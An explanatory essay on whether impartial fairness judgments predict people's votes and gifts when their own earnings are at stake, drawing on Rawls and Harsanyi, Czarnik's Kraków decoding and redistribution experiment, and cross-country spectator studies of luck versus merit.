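# Do impartial fairness judgments predict what people do when their own income is at stake?

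## Impartial judgment, self-interest and what it means to predict

An impartial fairness judgment is a view about how to divide something, held by a person who does not benefit from one division over another or does not yet know which share will be theirs. Philosophers have long used such judgments to work out what justice requires. Since the 1980s, researchers have also collected them from ordinary people, and in some experiments they then observed how people chose when their own income was at stake.

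Suppose that three people do one, two and four units of the same work, and someone must divide 84 euros among them. An outsider might follow the piecework norm, the view that pay should be proportional to the units each person completed, and pay 12, 24 and 48 euros. The outsider might also pay everyone 28, or go halfway and pay 20, 26 and 38. None of these choices affects the outsider's own income. If the person who did one unit divides the money instead, following the piecework norm means taking 12 euros rather than the 28 they would get from equal pay, a loss of 16 euros. The person who did four units has the opposite incentive, since equal pay would cost them 20 euros. In an experiment in Kraków, the same participants faced both kinds of question, as outsiders and with their own pay at stake.

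### Where the idea comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea to David Hume, who supposed that people set aside their own interests in imagination when they approve or disapprove of something. Hume used this to explain how people with different interests agree in their moral judgments. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), wrote of an "impartial spectator", a judge within themselves whom people must consult to compare their own interests properly with those of others. They begin by looking at their own conduct with another man's eyes and "from his station", as Smith put it. The spectator learns the details of a case and enters into the feelings of the people in it.

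In the twentieth century, two writers proposed another way to make choices impartial. The person choosing may care about their own prospects but does not know which position will be theirs. This lack of knowledge is called the veil of ignorance.

The economist John Harsanyi set out one version in 1953 and 1955. In it, a person chooses between societies with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the chosen society. If a society has *n* members with levels of well-being (utility) *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected utility there is *u*₁/*n* + *u*₂/*n* + … + *u*ₙ/*n*, which is the society's average utility. A rational chooser who maximises expected utility therefore picks the society with the highest average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi added that one can read the equal chances as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests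 the same weight, rather than as a guess about the odds.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a veil that hides more. In the "original position" of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), free and equal persons agree on the principles that will govern their society's basic institutions without knowing their class, their talents, their idea of a good life or their attitude to risk. Rawls thought such people would have no grounds for assuming equal chances. In the revised edition (1999), he argued that they should therefore compare alternatives by their worst outcomes, a rule known as maximin. He did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions, but thought it plausible when one cannot estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and could hardly accept some of the possible results of the other options. This reasoning leads towards the difference principle,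 which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, Rawls relied on maximin mainly to defend equal liberties and fair opportunity, and gave further arguments for the difference principle itself.

The two rules can lead to different choices when equalizing pay reduces the total. Suppose that paying the three workers equally destroys 18 of the 84 euros, so each gets 22, while piecework still pays 12, 24 and 48. Someone who looks only at the lowest share picks equality, because 22 is more than 12. Someone who has a one-in-three chance of each position and values every euro equally picks piecework, because its average of 28 is more than 22.

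Harsanyi's rule averages utility, however, and an extra euro usually means less to a person who already has many. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, the piecework gamble is worth the same as a certain 24 euros, which is still more than the 22 euros under equality. If utility is minus one divided by income, which implies a stronger dislike of risk, the gamble is worth only about 20.6 euros, so equality is better. Rawls accepted that the more people dislike risk, the closer average utility comes to the difference principle.

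Dividing 84 euros among three workers still differs from the problem Rawls addressed. He wrote that his principles apply to institutions, and warned that intuitions about allotting goods to particular people may mislead us about how to design a society. The original position is also purely hypothetical, so a laboratory result cannot refute it in the way a failed prediction refutes an empirical theory.

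But Rawls's argument touches on conduct in two places. He expected people who knew their own position to favor principles that suited it. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to call welfare taxes unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Rawls also required people behind the veil to choose only principles they could willingly keep once they learned their position, which he discussed as the "strains of commitment". If people endorse a division behind the veil but abandon it once they learn their position, that is evidence against their having been able to agree to it in good faith.

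### Three standpoints in the laboratory

Experimenters assign participants to roles based on these ideas. A spectator decides how others are paid, and the spectator's own pay does not depend on the division. A veiled chooser will be paid according to the division but does not yet know their position in it. A stakeholder has a share at risk and knows which share is theirs. The table applies these roles to the three workers, without any loss from levelling.

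| Standpoint | What the person knows | What the person stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator | Who did how much work | Nothing; any fee is the same whatever the division |
| Veiled chooser | That the positions are one, two and four units, but not which is theirs | 12, 24 or 48 euros under piecework pay; a certain 28 under equal pay |
| Stakeholder who did one unit | Their own position and the others' | 12 euros under piecework pay; 28 under equal pay |

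Judgments and choices from the first two rows count as impartial because the spectator has no stake and the veiled chooser lacks a piece of information. The laboratory veil hides much less than Rawls's. Participants know their own politics and taste for risk, and they can usually see the full list of possible payments, which puts them closer to Harsanyi's chooser.

*Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) compared the impartial roles directly, with 192 participants at a German university. In each of twelve rounds, three members of a group received a low, a medium and a high endowment totalling 120 units of experimental money, without knowing which position they held. A fourth member acted as spectator and received a fixed 60 units for deciding, on top of an endowment of their own. All four proposed how to split a further 180 units among the three positions, and chance then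 determined whose proposal took effect. In the most unequal round the endowments were 0, 20 and 100, so a proposer who wanted all three recipients to finish with 100 had to hand out 100, 80 and 0.

Spectators can be partial even when they have no financial stake in the split. Some spectators always had an endowment of 40, and they proposed equal final amounts for everyone 68% of the time, against 57% for the veiled choosers. Other spectators had drawn a low, medium or high position. Although their position had no bearing on the split, they proposed equal amounts only 54% of the time, and when they departed from equality they tended to favour recipients who shared their position. Low-endowment spectators gave low-endowment recipients about 20 units more than spectators with the fixed 40 did.

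It is also unclear which impartial role generally produces more equality. Aguiar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Traub and co-authors that found the reverse of the German result. In that study, umpires with no stake minded inequality much less than people who imagined receiving an income from the distribution.

Cettolin and Riedl (2013), in *Justice under Uncertainty*, used spectators instead of a veil of ignorance because people behind the veil may prefer equal shares as insurance against a bad draw, and researchers need separate evidence to distinguish this motive from a concern for fairness. They use "justice" for decisions by people without a stake and "fairness" for decisions by people with one, though most economists use the words interchangeably.

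### Hypothetical answers and paid choices

Researchers can study any of these standpoints through hypothetical questions or through decisions that move real money. In 1984, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked students how they would divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between Jones, who gets 100 units of benefit from each grapefruit and none from avocados, and Smith, who gets 20 from either fruit. The division was hypothetical, but the answers followed an intelligible pattern. When the units represented nutritional needs, most students gave Jones 4 grapefruits and Smith everything else, leaving each with 400 units. When the units represented tastes, most gave Jones all the grapefruits and Smith all the avocados.

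In Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), small groups of students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, knowing that they would then be randomly assigned to an income class and paid real money accordingly. Almost all chose to maximise average income subject to a floor for the worst-off, rather than adopt Rawls's principle or maximise the average without a floor.

Tausch, Potters and Riedl (2010), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Pensions*, review both kinds of study and give economists' usual reason for paying participants, which is that survey respondents can say they would support the needy at no cost to themselves. This is a good reason, but payment has a different effect in each role. A spectator's real decision changes how much money strangers receive but not the spectator's own fee, so payment makes the decision matter without making any answer profitable.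 A veiled chooser who decides for real money is accepting or refusing a gamble. Payment attaches a known cost to holding a particular view of fairness only for a stakeholder.

If people favour high taxes in a questionnaire about strangers and then vote for low taxes on their own earnings, the gap may not be due to self-interest alone, because the money has also become real. Some of the gap might have appeared even if they had remained spectators and moved real money between strangers. A cleaner design keeps the money either real or hypothetical throughout and changes only whether people have a stake.

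Self-interest clearly affects people's choices once they know their position. According to Tausch and colleagues, people in disadvantaged positions want more redistribution than people in advantaged ones. Many of the advantaged nevertheless choose some redistribution at their own expense, especially when luck rather than effort produced the inequality. Because stakeholders neither take all they can get nor ignore their own position, impartial judgments help predict their choices but don't predict them perfectly. Whether that counts as prediction depends on what one means by "predict".

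### Three meanings of "predict"

Much of the relevant evidence comes from redistribution games, experiments in which participants with unequal incomes choose taxes or transfers that change their real payments. In a simple version, everyone's income is taxed at the same rate and the revenue is split equally. If the three workers start from piecework pay, a 0% tax leaves them with 12, 24 and 48 euros, a 100% tax gives each of them 28, and a 50% tax produces the halfway division of 20, 26 and 38. A participant's tax vote is the rate they propose.

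Impartial judgments could predict tax votes in three senses. The first is *matching averages*, where the typical rate that people call fair as spectators is also the typical rate they vote for as stakeholders. The second is *ranking people*, where those who favour more redistribution than others as spectators also vote for more of it than others when they have a stake. The third is *rule-keeping*, where each person votes for the rate that follows from the rule they stated.

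The tax rate people judge fair as spectators can differ completely from the one they vote for when their own income is at stake. In an invented example, four participants first say, as spectators, what tax rate would be fair. The table shows their votes in two different situations.

| Participant | Rate judged fair as spectator | Tax vote if all four have high incomes | Tax vote if only Clara and Dan have high incomes |
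|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Ben | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| Clara | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Dan | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 50% |

When all four have high incomes, each votes for half the rate they called fair, less five percentage points. Their ranking stays the same, and the correlation between judgment and vote is a perfect 1, because shifting or shrinking everyone's rate in the same way doesn't change a correlation. A researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that impartial judgments predict behaviour extremely well, even though nobody voted for the rate they called fair and the average vote was 20%, compared with an average fair rate of 50%.

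The last column can mislead in the opposite way, because the average vote matches the impartial judgments even though every individual has departed from their stated view. Anna and Ben, who favoured low taxes as spectators, now have low incomes and vote for 80%, while Clara and Dan vote for 20%. The two pairs' changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel out in the average, but the ranking is reversed.

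Rule-keeping is the most demanding of the three. If everyone keeps to their rule, the averages must match and the ranking must hold, but the table shows that neither result guarantees rule-keeping. It is also the hardest to test, because the stated rule has to be specific enough for a vote to break it. If someone says that pay should follow the units of work, their rule implies a tax rate of zero on piecework pay, so a vote for 50% breaks it. But almost any rate is compatible with a rule that everybody deserves a decent share.

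## What people call fair when pay has been earned

Most of the students in a 2005 experiment in Kraków endorsed pay per unit of work when they divided money among three other people. That rule is specific enough to tell whether a later vote violates it. The sociologist Szymon Czarnik wanted to compare the students' judgments with the taxes they would later propose on their own earnings, so he needed work whose value they could assess (*Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, 2006). He objected that other experimenters usually assign unequal incomes by lottery or test score. With test scores, it is unclear why a given score should earn a given sum, and participants may silently reject the whole pay scheme.

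### The 105-złoty question

The students in Kraków were given passages from a medieval chronicle to decode. Each sheet had a passage of the same length, with a symbol in place of each character and the key at the top, and each student would decode one, two or four sheets. The students also secretly quoted a price for each of these workloads, and the lowest bidders were to get extra work at the prices they had quoted. Of the 72 students who went on to the later sessions, 92% quoted less than the 15 Polish złoty (PLN) a sheet that Czarnik eventually paid.

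He concluded that all but six students had no reason to be dissatisfied with what they earned. That is reasonable if it refers only to their own rate of pay. But the students received their workloads in envelopes at the start, so nobody chose to do one sheet rather than four. A student could be happy with 15 PLN a sheet and still resent that someone else had the chance to earn 60 PLN.

Before they opened the envelopes or learned the rate, the students answered a question about three people. Person A had solved one sheet, Person B two and Person C four, and the student had 105 PLN to distribute among them. Under the piecework norm, each of the seven sheets earns 15 PLN, so A gets 15, B 30 and C 60.

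Czarnik describes these answers as decisions behind the veil of ignorance because the students did not yet know their own position. But the question was hypothetical and concerned other people, so the answers could not have changed the students' pay even if they had known their position. The students were judging as spectators, and they were not paid for these answers. Rawls's parties, by contrast, choose principles for a society in which they themselves will live.

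The difference affects which answer looks attractive. Equalizing pay does not reduce the total here, so someone who dislikes risk and doesn't know which income they will get should prefer a certain 35 PLN to an equal chance of 15, 30 or 60 PLN.

The work complicates this, since C does four times as much of it as A. If decoding a sheet is as unpleasant as losing 7.50 PLN, the division that leaves all three equally well off is 25–32.50–47.50, halfway between equal pay and piecework. This reasoning leads to 15–30–60 only if decoding a sheet is as unpleasant as losing the full 15 PLN, and 92% of the students had offered to do the work for less. So the students who chose piecework pay were probably not imagining that they could be any of the three and guarding against a bad outcome, but seem to have thought that C had earned the higher pay.

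### Scoring the answers

To compare the answers on one scale, Czarnik pictured the payments as weights on a lever, hanging one, two and four units from the pivot to match the number of sheets. Each weight's turning force is its size times its distance from the pivot. Payments of *a*, *b* and *c* therefore exert a total force of 1*a* + 2*b* + 4*c*, which for piecework pay is 15 + 60 + 240 = 315. The proportionality index, π, divides the force of a proposed division by this figure:

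π = (1*a* + 2*b* + 4*c*) / 315

| Division among A, B and C (PLN) | 1*a* + 2*b* + 4*c* | π |
|---|---|---|
| 35–35–35 (equal pay) | 35 + 70 + 140 = 245 | 0.78 |
| 20–35–50 | 20 + 70 + 200 = 290 | 0.92 |
| 15–30–60 (piecework pay) | 15 + 60 + 240 = 315 | 1 |
| 10–20–75 | 10 + 40 + 300 = 350 | 1.11 |

Moving money from someone who did fewer sheets to someone who did more raises the index, and moving it the other way lowers it. Moving one złoty from A to C adds 3/315, or a little under 0.01.

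Of the 72 students, 42 (58%) chose piecework pay. The other 30 departed from it in both directions, with scores from 0.92 (for 20–35–50) to 1.11 (for 10–20–75). Nobody chose equal pay, which would have scored 0.78, or went even halfway to it, which would have scored 0.89. The lowest score is about what a 36% tax on piecework pay would produce if all the revenue were shared equally. A sample this small could have missed a view held by one student in 25.

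The index also gives the same score to different divisions. A division has two free quantities, since the third payment is whatever remains of the 105 PLN, and a single number cannot record both. Czarnik notes that 17–27–61 also scores exactly 1. So does every division in which A receives 2*c* − 105 and B receives 210 − 3*c*, where *c* is C's pay. These range from 0–52.50–52.50, which pays A nothing, to 35–0–70, which pays B nothing, and neither is piecework. None of the Kraków students reached a score of 1 with a division other than piecework, so the count of 42 is sound, but a reader could not tell this from the scores alone.

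Czarnik suspected that more students would have supported proportional pay if the total had been 70 PLN, because 10–20–40 is easier to spot than 15–30–60. Some of the 30 may have wanted proportional pay and settled on round numbers instead. But with an easier total, students with no firm view of fairness might also choose proportional pay because it is the neatest pattern.

### The rivals of piecework pay

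In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) distinguish three views of when inequality is fair. Egalitarians regard no inequality as fair, whatever its source. Libertarians accept any inequality that comes from a fair procedure, even if it is due to luck. Meritocrats, as the paper uses the term, accept inequality due to performance but not inequality due to luck. This view is close to what other writers call liberal egalitarianism, which holds people responsible for their choices and corrects only for circumstances they did not choose.

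Suppose one person decodes two sheets and another decodes four. In the first case below, both earn 15 PLN a sheet. In the second, a coin flip has doubled the other person's rate to 30 PLN.

| Rule | Same rate for both (90 PLN in total) | Rates of 15 and 30 PLN (150 PLN in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 45 and 45 | 75 and 75 |
| Pay by the value of output, whatever its cause | 30 and 60 | 30 and 120 |
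| Correct only for luck | 30 and 60 | 50 and 100 |

The Kraków question resembles the first case, in which two of the three rules give the same answer. The 42 students who chose 15–30–60 may have thought that people should keep whatever their output is worth, or that C had put in four times the effort and luck had played no part. Their answers don't show which reason they had. Under the piecework norm, pay depends only on the number of sheets, so in the second case it gives 50 and 100, the same as the rule that corrects for luck. The two would give different answers if luck affected the number of sheets, for example because one person received a smudged key.

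Almås and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and co-authors that separated the rules by letting each student choose how much to invest while the experimenters set the rate of return. The students then met in pairs, saw both investments and both rates, and proposed how to split the joint proceeds. Each proposal had an even chance of taking effect. An egalitarian would split the money equally, a libertarian would let each student keep what their investment had returned, and someone who corrects only for luck would consider the investments and ignore the rates. The researchers estimated that a substantial share of students held each view. They needed a statistical model to do so because the students had a stake in the split, so their proposals mixed fairness with self-interest.

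### Where proportional pay becomes disputable

Payment per sheet makes proportionality about as obvious as it can be. The sheets are the same size, each person's contribution is a whole number, and nobody's work depends on anybody else's. The students could imagine doing the work because they were about to do it. Speed didn't matter, because each student had a fixed number of sheets to finish. If pay had depended on how many sheets they could decode in an hour, quick readers would have earned more, and someone who thinks pay should be corrected for luck could ask whether they deserved to earn more for a talent they had not chosen.

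Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, summarise an experiment by Peter Andre that randomly gave some workers a higher piece rate than others. Workers with the higher rate did much more work. Spectators rewarded people for the work they had done and made no allowance for the low rate that had discouraged some of them. They followed something like the piecework norm even though luck had helped to produce the difference in output.

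In an experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom, spectators also accepted more inequality when luck determined who could work than when it directly determined the payments. Luck played a similar role in Kraków, where an envelope determined whether a student could earn 15, 30 or 60 PLN. The 105 PLN question left out how A, B and C got their workloads, so the students never had to say whether that mattered.

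Preuss and colleagues ran their own test of luck in opportunities with 1,170 Americans from a consumer survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Two workers competed for a single prize, and a spectator could move part of it from the winner to the loser. For some pairs, a coin flip might decide the winner. For others, the experimenters multiplied each worker's output by a randomly assigned number, so a worker who completed 20 tasks with a multiplier of 1.2 would beat one who completed 22 with a multiplier of 1. Spectators moved an average of 27.6% of the prize in the coin-flip pairs and 23.3% in the multiplier pairs.

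Much of this gap seems to arise because spectators underestimated how often a multiplier advantage changes who wins. Most workers perform about equally well, so even a small advantage often changes the result. When the researchers told spectators how likely it was that the better worker had won, the gap shrank considerably. Two people can therefore agree that luck deserves no reward and still disagree about a payment because they differ on how much luck affected it.

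Need is another reason people depart from proportionality, because it gives a person a claim that does not depend on what they did. Most students recognised such a claim in the nutritional version of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem. The Kraków students knew only how many sheets A, B and C had each solved, so they had no information about need.

### Do spectators elsewhere agree?

In November 2015, 2,890 members of the German Internet Panel, a regular survey of a cross-section of the population, completed two tasks in which they chose how to divide real money between two strangers. They preferred equal amounts, even though both tasks included another option that would have given one stranger more and the other no less.

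The German recipients had done nothing to earn the money, so the piecework norm could not apply, and their case does not contradict the Kraków result even though it looks like the reverse. When money arrives like manna from heaven, as Almås and colleagues put it, all fairness views imply equality. An experiment by James Konow in 2000, which they also review, is a closer comparison. Students in Los Angeles divided real earnings between two people who had done a task. The students knew exactly how much each person had done and paid them roughly in proportion to it, so the Kraków answers do not appear to depend on the money being imaginary.

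Since then, researchers have run a simpler version of the spectator experiment across whole populations. One of two workers starts with 6 dollars and the other with nothing, and the spectator can leave the money as it is or redistribute it. Only the reason for the gap varies between conditions. In one, a lottery decided who got the money, and in another, the more productive worker got it. Researchers usually measure the inequality after the spectator's decision with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their payments divided by the total. It is 1 if one worker keeps everything and 0 if both receive the same amount.

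Spectators in the United States left more inequality in place than spectators in Norway, whether it came from productivity or luck. Both groups accepted more inequality when it came from productivity than from luck, by about 0.20 on the Gini scale in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Almås and colleagues report that the two populations had similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

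The same team later ran the experiment in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. About 65,000 people each made one decision about how to pay a real pair of workers, with three options: 6 dollars and 0, 4.50 and 1.50, or 3 and 3. In a third condition, luck had again chosen the winner, but half of any money taken from that worker was lost, so equal pay meant 2 dollars each. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.37 when luck had produced the gap, 0.68 when productivity had, and 0.42 when luck had but half of the transferred money was lost. This loss thus changed people's decisions far less than learning that the winner had been the better worker.

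This design may misclassify spectators who follow the piecework norm. If the loser did four-fifths as much work as the winner, proportional pay would be about $3.33 for the winner and $2.67 for the loser. The closest of the three options is an equal split, so the researchers would count a spectator who chose it as an egalitarian. Giving everything to the better worker is a much cruder way to reward merit than paying per sheet, and some people who reject it may still want pay to follow output closely.

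Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fairness Across the World* that the countries disagree mainly about luck. The meritocratic view is most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a release on the study's publication in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that were due to chance. Norwegians left the least inequality of any population, and the Chinese left the most. Members of the team then asked adults in both countries to divide rewards between children. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Chinese adults accepted luck-based inequality between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none. A finding from Polish students therefore cannot be generalized to all people, especially when luck is involved.

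Even within one country, estimates of how many people hold each view vary widely. Most of these studies estimate the shares by comparing groups that each saw a different condition. The egalitarian share is the proportion who equalise pay when the better worker won, and the libertarian share is the proportion who leave everything with the winner of a lottery. The meritocratic share is the proportion who favour the winner when performance decided who won, minus the proportion who do so when luck decided. Everyone else falls outside the three views.

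Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, applied this method to 271 MBA students at Cornell University and to four samples of the general American population. The four population samples came from the comparison with Norway, the New York Fed survey, Cohn and co-authors (2023), and Harrs and Sterba's *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (2025).

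| Spectators | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 10% | 23% | 23% | 44% |
| Americans, comparison with Norway | 15% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Americans, New York Fed survey | 9% | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| Americans, Cohn and co-authors | 17% | 60% | 13% | 9% |
| Americans, Harrs and Sterba | 15% | 45% | 9% | 31% |

The libertarian share among ordinary Americans ranges from 9% to 40%, so the estimate depends heavily on the sample and the exact procedure. Egalitarians are a minority in every row, though, which is consistent with the absence of equal splits in Kraków.

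Harrs and Sterba had each of 1,975 Americans decide in both conditions, so they could classify individuals instead of comparing groups. About half were meritocrats (49.7%), 11.9% were egalitarians and 5.3% were libertarians. The remaining third made pairs of choices that fit none of the definitions.

The MBA students each made decisions about three pairs of workers who had competed at an encryption task. They could move money within a pair in steps of 50 cents, and one of their decisions took effect. In their first decisions, they left inequality at a Gini coefficient of 0.43 when luck determined the winner and 0.61 when performance did, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in the four American samples combined. When half of the transferred money was lost, the coefficient was 0.21 higher than when redistribution was free, whereas the general American sample that faced the same cost hardly reacted.

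Many of the MBA students who fitted none of the three views were what Preuss and colleagues call "moderates". These students, about a fifth of all those in the study, took more from a lucky winner than from a productive one but let the lucky winner stay ahead. A typical moderate might move 2 dollars of a lottery winner's 6 to the loser, but only 1 dollar if the winner had done more work. Like meritocrats, moderates distinguish merit from luck, but they also give some weight to who had the money first.

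## What the same people did in the Kraków tax game

After decoding their sheets, the 72 students returned in groups of six for a redistribution game with their own earnings at stake. Each group had two students who had earned 15 PLN, two who had earned 30 and two who had earned 60. The students had answered the earlier 105-złoty question as spectators.

### One round of the game

The students played in pairs whose members had earned 15 and 30, 30 and 60, or 15 and 60 PLN from decoding, and each began every round with that income. Each proposed a tax rate from 0% to 100% without seeing the other's proposal, and the average of the two proposals became the rate for both. The computer then removed 10% or 30% of the revenue, which Czarnik calls the fiscal cost, and shared the rest equally between them. After the tax, either student could give the other any part of their remaining income, and these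 gifts had no fiscal cost.

If *p* is a student's income before tax, *p̄* the average income in the pair, *T* the tax rate and *C* the fiscal cost, then the student's income after tax is

p′ = (1 − T)p + T(1 − C)p̄

The first term is what the student keeps. The second is an equal share of the revenue that survives.

In a 15–60 pair with a tax rate of 50% and a fiscal cost of 10%, the low earner pays 7.50 PLN and the high earner pays 30, for a total of 37.50. The fiscal cost removes 3.75, and each student gets half of the remaining 33.75, or about 16.88. The low earner finishes with 24.38 PLN, a gain of 9.38, and the high earner with 46.88, a loss of 13.13.

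The efficiency loss, the share of taxed money that disappears instead of reaching anyone, is 10% in this example, but 29% of what the high earner loses never reaches the low earner. The two figures differ because the low earner pays tax too. Part of the revenue goes from the low earner to the computer and back, and the efficiency loss applies to that part as well. The difference between the figures grows as the two incomes get proportionally closer.

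| Pair (PLN) | Fiscal cost | Low earner's gain at 50% tax | High earner's loss at 50% tax | Share of that loss reaching the low earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | 10% | 2.63 | 4.88 | 54% |
| 15–30 | 30% | 0.38 | 7.13 | 5% |
| 30–60 | 10% | 5.25 | 9.75 | 54% |
| 30–60 | 30% | 0.75 | 14.25 | 5% |
| 15–60 | 10% | 9.38 | 13.13 | 71% |
| 15–60 | 30% | 5.63 | 16.88 | 33% |

### Why a gift beats the tax

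Subtracting *p* from both sides of the formula gives the change in a student's income, which is T × [(1 − C)p̄ − p]. The bracketed part does not depend on the tax rate, so each extra point of tax makes the student richer if it is positive and poorer if it is negative. In the example it is 18.75 for the low earner and −26.25 for the high earner. It was positive for the low earner and negative for the high earner in all six versions of the game, so a purely selfish low earner would always vote for 100% and a purely selfish high earner for 0%. The average of those two votes is 50%, which is why Czarnik calculates gains and losses at that rate.

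Both students could do better without the tax. Suppose the high earner in the 15–60 pair always votes for 0% and considers giving 11 PLN. The table shows what each student would finish with.

| | High earner gives 11 PLN | High earner gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low earner votes for 0% | Low 26.00, high 49.00 | Low 15.00, high 60.00 |
| Low earner votes for 100% | Low 35.38, high 35.88 | Low 24.38, high 46.88 |

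Regardless of what the other player does, the low earner gains 9.38 PLN by voting for 100% and the high earner saves 11 PLN by giving nothing. If both act selfishly, the low earner finishes with 24.38 PLN and the high earner with 46.88 PLN, although a gift and no tax would have left them with 26 and 49 PLN. Czarnik compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate.

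In this pair, any gift between 9.38 and 13.13 PLN would have left both earners better off than the selfish tax votes would. In a 15–30 pair with a fiscal cost of 30%, a gift of just 1 PLN would have done the same, and the high earner would have ended up with over 6 PLN more.

The gift came after the tax, so a low earner who voted for 0% had to trust the high earner to give. But the students played twelve rounds in a row with the same partner, so high earners could keep giving in return for low votes, and low earners could punish a stingy partner in the next round.

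### How they voted

After a four-round trial, each student played four games of twelve rounds. They played two games with one partner, one at each fiscal cost, and then two with a partner from the other income group. Students who had earned 15 PLN were always the low earner, and those who had earned 60 were always the high earner. Those who had earned 30 played both parts, depending on the partner. The students could not talk to each other, but their screens showed a record of both players' votes, gifts and incomes. At the end, each student received their average final income over all the rounds in cash.

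The table shows averages from the games with first partners, with eleven or twelve games in each row. Gifts are net of anything the low earner sent back.

| Pair (PLN) | Fiscal cost | High earner's tax vote | Low earner's tax vote | High earner's final income | Low earner's final income | Gift to low earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | 10% | 1.3% | 56.7% | 26.80 | 16.90 | 0.38 |
| 15–30 | 30% | 2.2% | 40.9% | 26.29 | 15.80 | 0.64 |
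| 30–60 | 10% | 1.8% | 58.8% | 51.91 | 35.36 | 2.18 |
| 30–60 | 30% | 1.8% | 54.0% | 49.72 | 32.76 | 2.34 |
| 15–60 | 10% | 4.4% | 78.6% | 48.76 | 23.14 | 0.35 |
| 15–60 | 30% | 5.1% | 74.8% | 46.21 | 19.80 | 0.30 |

High earners voted almost exactly as selfish players would. This is weak evidence of selfishness because most of the 72 students had endorsed the piecework norm, and a high earner who believes in piecework pay should also vote for a 0% tax. The two motives would lead to different votes only among high earners who had called a more equal division fair. For example, a student who had earned 60 PLN but thought 50 was fair pay for four sheets would break their own rule by keeping all 60. Czarnik does not report how such students behaved, and there cannot have been many of them.

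Low earners voted for far more tax than the piecework norm allows, but for less than a selfish player would. This difference is hard to interpret, because an average vote of 57% could come from moderates or from a mix of people who always voted for 100% and people who always voted for nothing. In the 15–60 pairs with a 10% fiscal cost, low earners voted about 21 points below the selfish vote, which cost them around 2 PLN a round. In the 15–30 pairs with a 30% fiscal cost, they voted 59 points below it and gave up only 0.22 PLN. Low earners may still have cared somewhat about fairness, and this seems to have affected their votes most when it cost them the least money.

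Low earners' votes also varied with the size of the income gap. They voted for about 20 points more tax in the 15–60 pairs than in the other pairs, though the difference was statistically significant only when the fiscal cost was 30%.

Gifts were small, but they helped low earners more than the tax did where most of the taxed money was lost. In the 15–30 pairs with a 30% cost, low earners gained 0.80 PLN on average, with 0.64 coming from gifts and 0.16 from the tax, which took about 3 PLN from their partners. In the 30–60 pairs with the same cost, low earners finished with 32.76 PLN. If their partners had voted for 0% and given nothing, low earners would have finished with only 30.75 PLN even if they had voted for 100%.

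Students who had earned 60 PLN gave at least six times as much to partners who had earned 30 as to partners who had earned 15, so sympathy for the poorest does not explain the gifts. Perhaps the high tax votes in the 15–60 pairs discouraged giving. Czarnik (2006) reports some "crowding-out", economists' term for compulsory transfers displacing voluntary ones, in a conference abstract on the same experiment, *Solidarity in the shadow of class-struggle history*. With only a dozen pairs of each kind, though, one or two generous students could have raised an average considerably.

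### Indifference to waste

When the fiscal cost rose from 10% to 30%, low earners in the 15–30 pairs lowered the tax rate they voted for by 16 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant reduction (p = 0.042), and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing three kinds of pair. At the higher cost, they still voted for a 41% tax, which gave them one złoty for every twenty or so their partners lost.

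Czarnik contrasts this with surveys in which respondents say that no transfer should take place if more than 20–30% of it would be lost (a figure he takes from a 2003 paper by Beckman, Formby and Smith). In Kraków, at least 29% of what the high earner lost never reached the low earner, even in the most efficient version of the game, and in the least efficient version the loss was as high as 95%. Someone who strictly applied the survey rule would therefore have voted for little or no tax in any of the games.

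But the students may not have thought of the loss in this way. The game's rules expressed the cost as 10% or 30% of revenue. A student unwilling to support any transfer that wastes more than 30% might have voted for a tax with a "10% cost" without realizing that, in a 15–30 pair, the low earner would receive only 54% of what the high earner lost. Students could have worked this out from the incomes on the screen, but only by comparing one player's gain with the other's loss.

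Survey answers are also less orderly than a limit of 20–30% suggests. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) used a 2006 Finnish mail survey to ask people whether they would support a higher tax on top earners to help the poorest if part of the money disappeared. Each respondent saw one of four rates of loss. The researchers weighted the answers to match the Finnish population.

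| Share of the money lost | In favour | Against | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.6% | 36.3% | 34.1% |
| 75% | 28.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| 94% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| 98.5% | 23.5% | 44.1% | 32.4% |

More people opposed the transfer than supported it at every rate, which agrees with Czarnik's account. Yet almost a quarter supported it when only 1.50 euros of every 100 would reach the poor, and support was only six percentage points higher when half the money would reach them. So people with no money at stake in a game can also be indifferent to how much is wasted. The form of the question made a large difference. When the same respondents chose between two wage distributions, 58% to 72% preferred the more equal one, even though average wages were about 10% higher in the other.

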